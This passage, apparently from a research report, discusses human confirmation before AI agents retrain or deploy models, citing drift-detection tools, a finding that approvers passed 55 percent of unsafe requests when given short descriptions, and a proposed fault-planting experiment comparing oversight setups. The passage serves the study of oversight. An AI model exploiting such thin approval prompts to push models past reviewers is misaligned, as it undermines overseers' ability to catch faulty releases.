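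The Act generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market before the new dates unless their design later changes significantly. Routine retraining with the same features seems unlikely to count as such a change, but adding new kinds of data might.

### Evidence on confirmation before retraining

None of the 45 agents that Rahman and colleagues surveyed continually retrained on new data or detected drift automatically. The retail forecasting agent they describe is only an illustration.

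Some newer systems include parts of the process:

- *Nautilus Compass* (2026) detects when a language-model agent drifts from its intended task. Users mark its alerts as right or wrong, a retraining command uses those labels to adjust the detector's reference examples, and an automatic test compares the old and new versions. The developers estimate that choosing borderline alerts for labelling could cut users' work tenfold, but they have not tested this with users.
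- *Responsible LLM Deployment for High-Stake Decisions by Decentralized Technologies and Human-AI Interactions* (2025) proposes sending uncertain cases to experts and retraining on their answers, either periodically or after accuracy drops.

In both designs, people mainly supply better training data, which is different from deciding whether a new model should be deployed. Neither system is a data science agent.

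No published study appears to have measured whether requiring a person to confirm before an agent retrains or releases a model prevents harm. The nearest evidence comes from Hossain and colleagues' approval screens, where people approved 55 percent of unsafe requests when they saw only a short description. A request such as "Replace model 3 with model 4? Accuracy is up 2.5 points" gives an approver about as little information, even though it would be true in the branch-only example.

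In an experiment based on that example, researchers could have an agent produce a series of churn models and plant a fault in some of them, such as mislabelled accounts or a sharp fall in one group's recall. They would compare four ways of deciding on a release: automatic tests alone, a person who sees only overall accuracy, a person who sees results for each group, and automatic tests followed by review from a person who sees results for each group. The researchers should count good updates that people delay or reject as well as faulty models that get through, because the bank also loses customers when it keeps an outdated model.

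Some of the planted faults should affect groups that the automatic tests do not cover. Software can easily catch a fall in recall among branch-only customers if its tests include them, so a human approver adds most by noticing a group that nobody thought to test.
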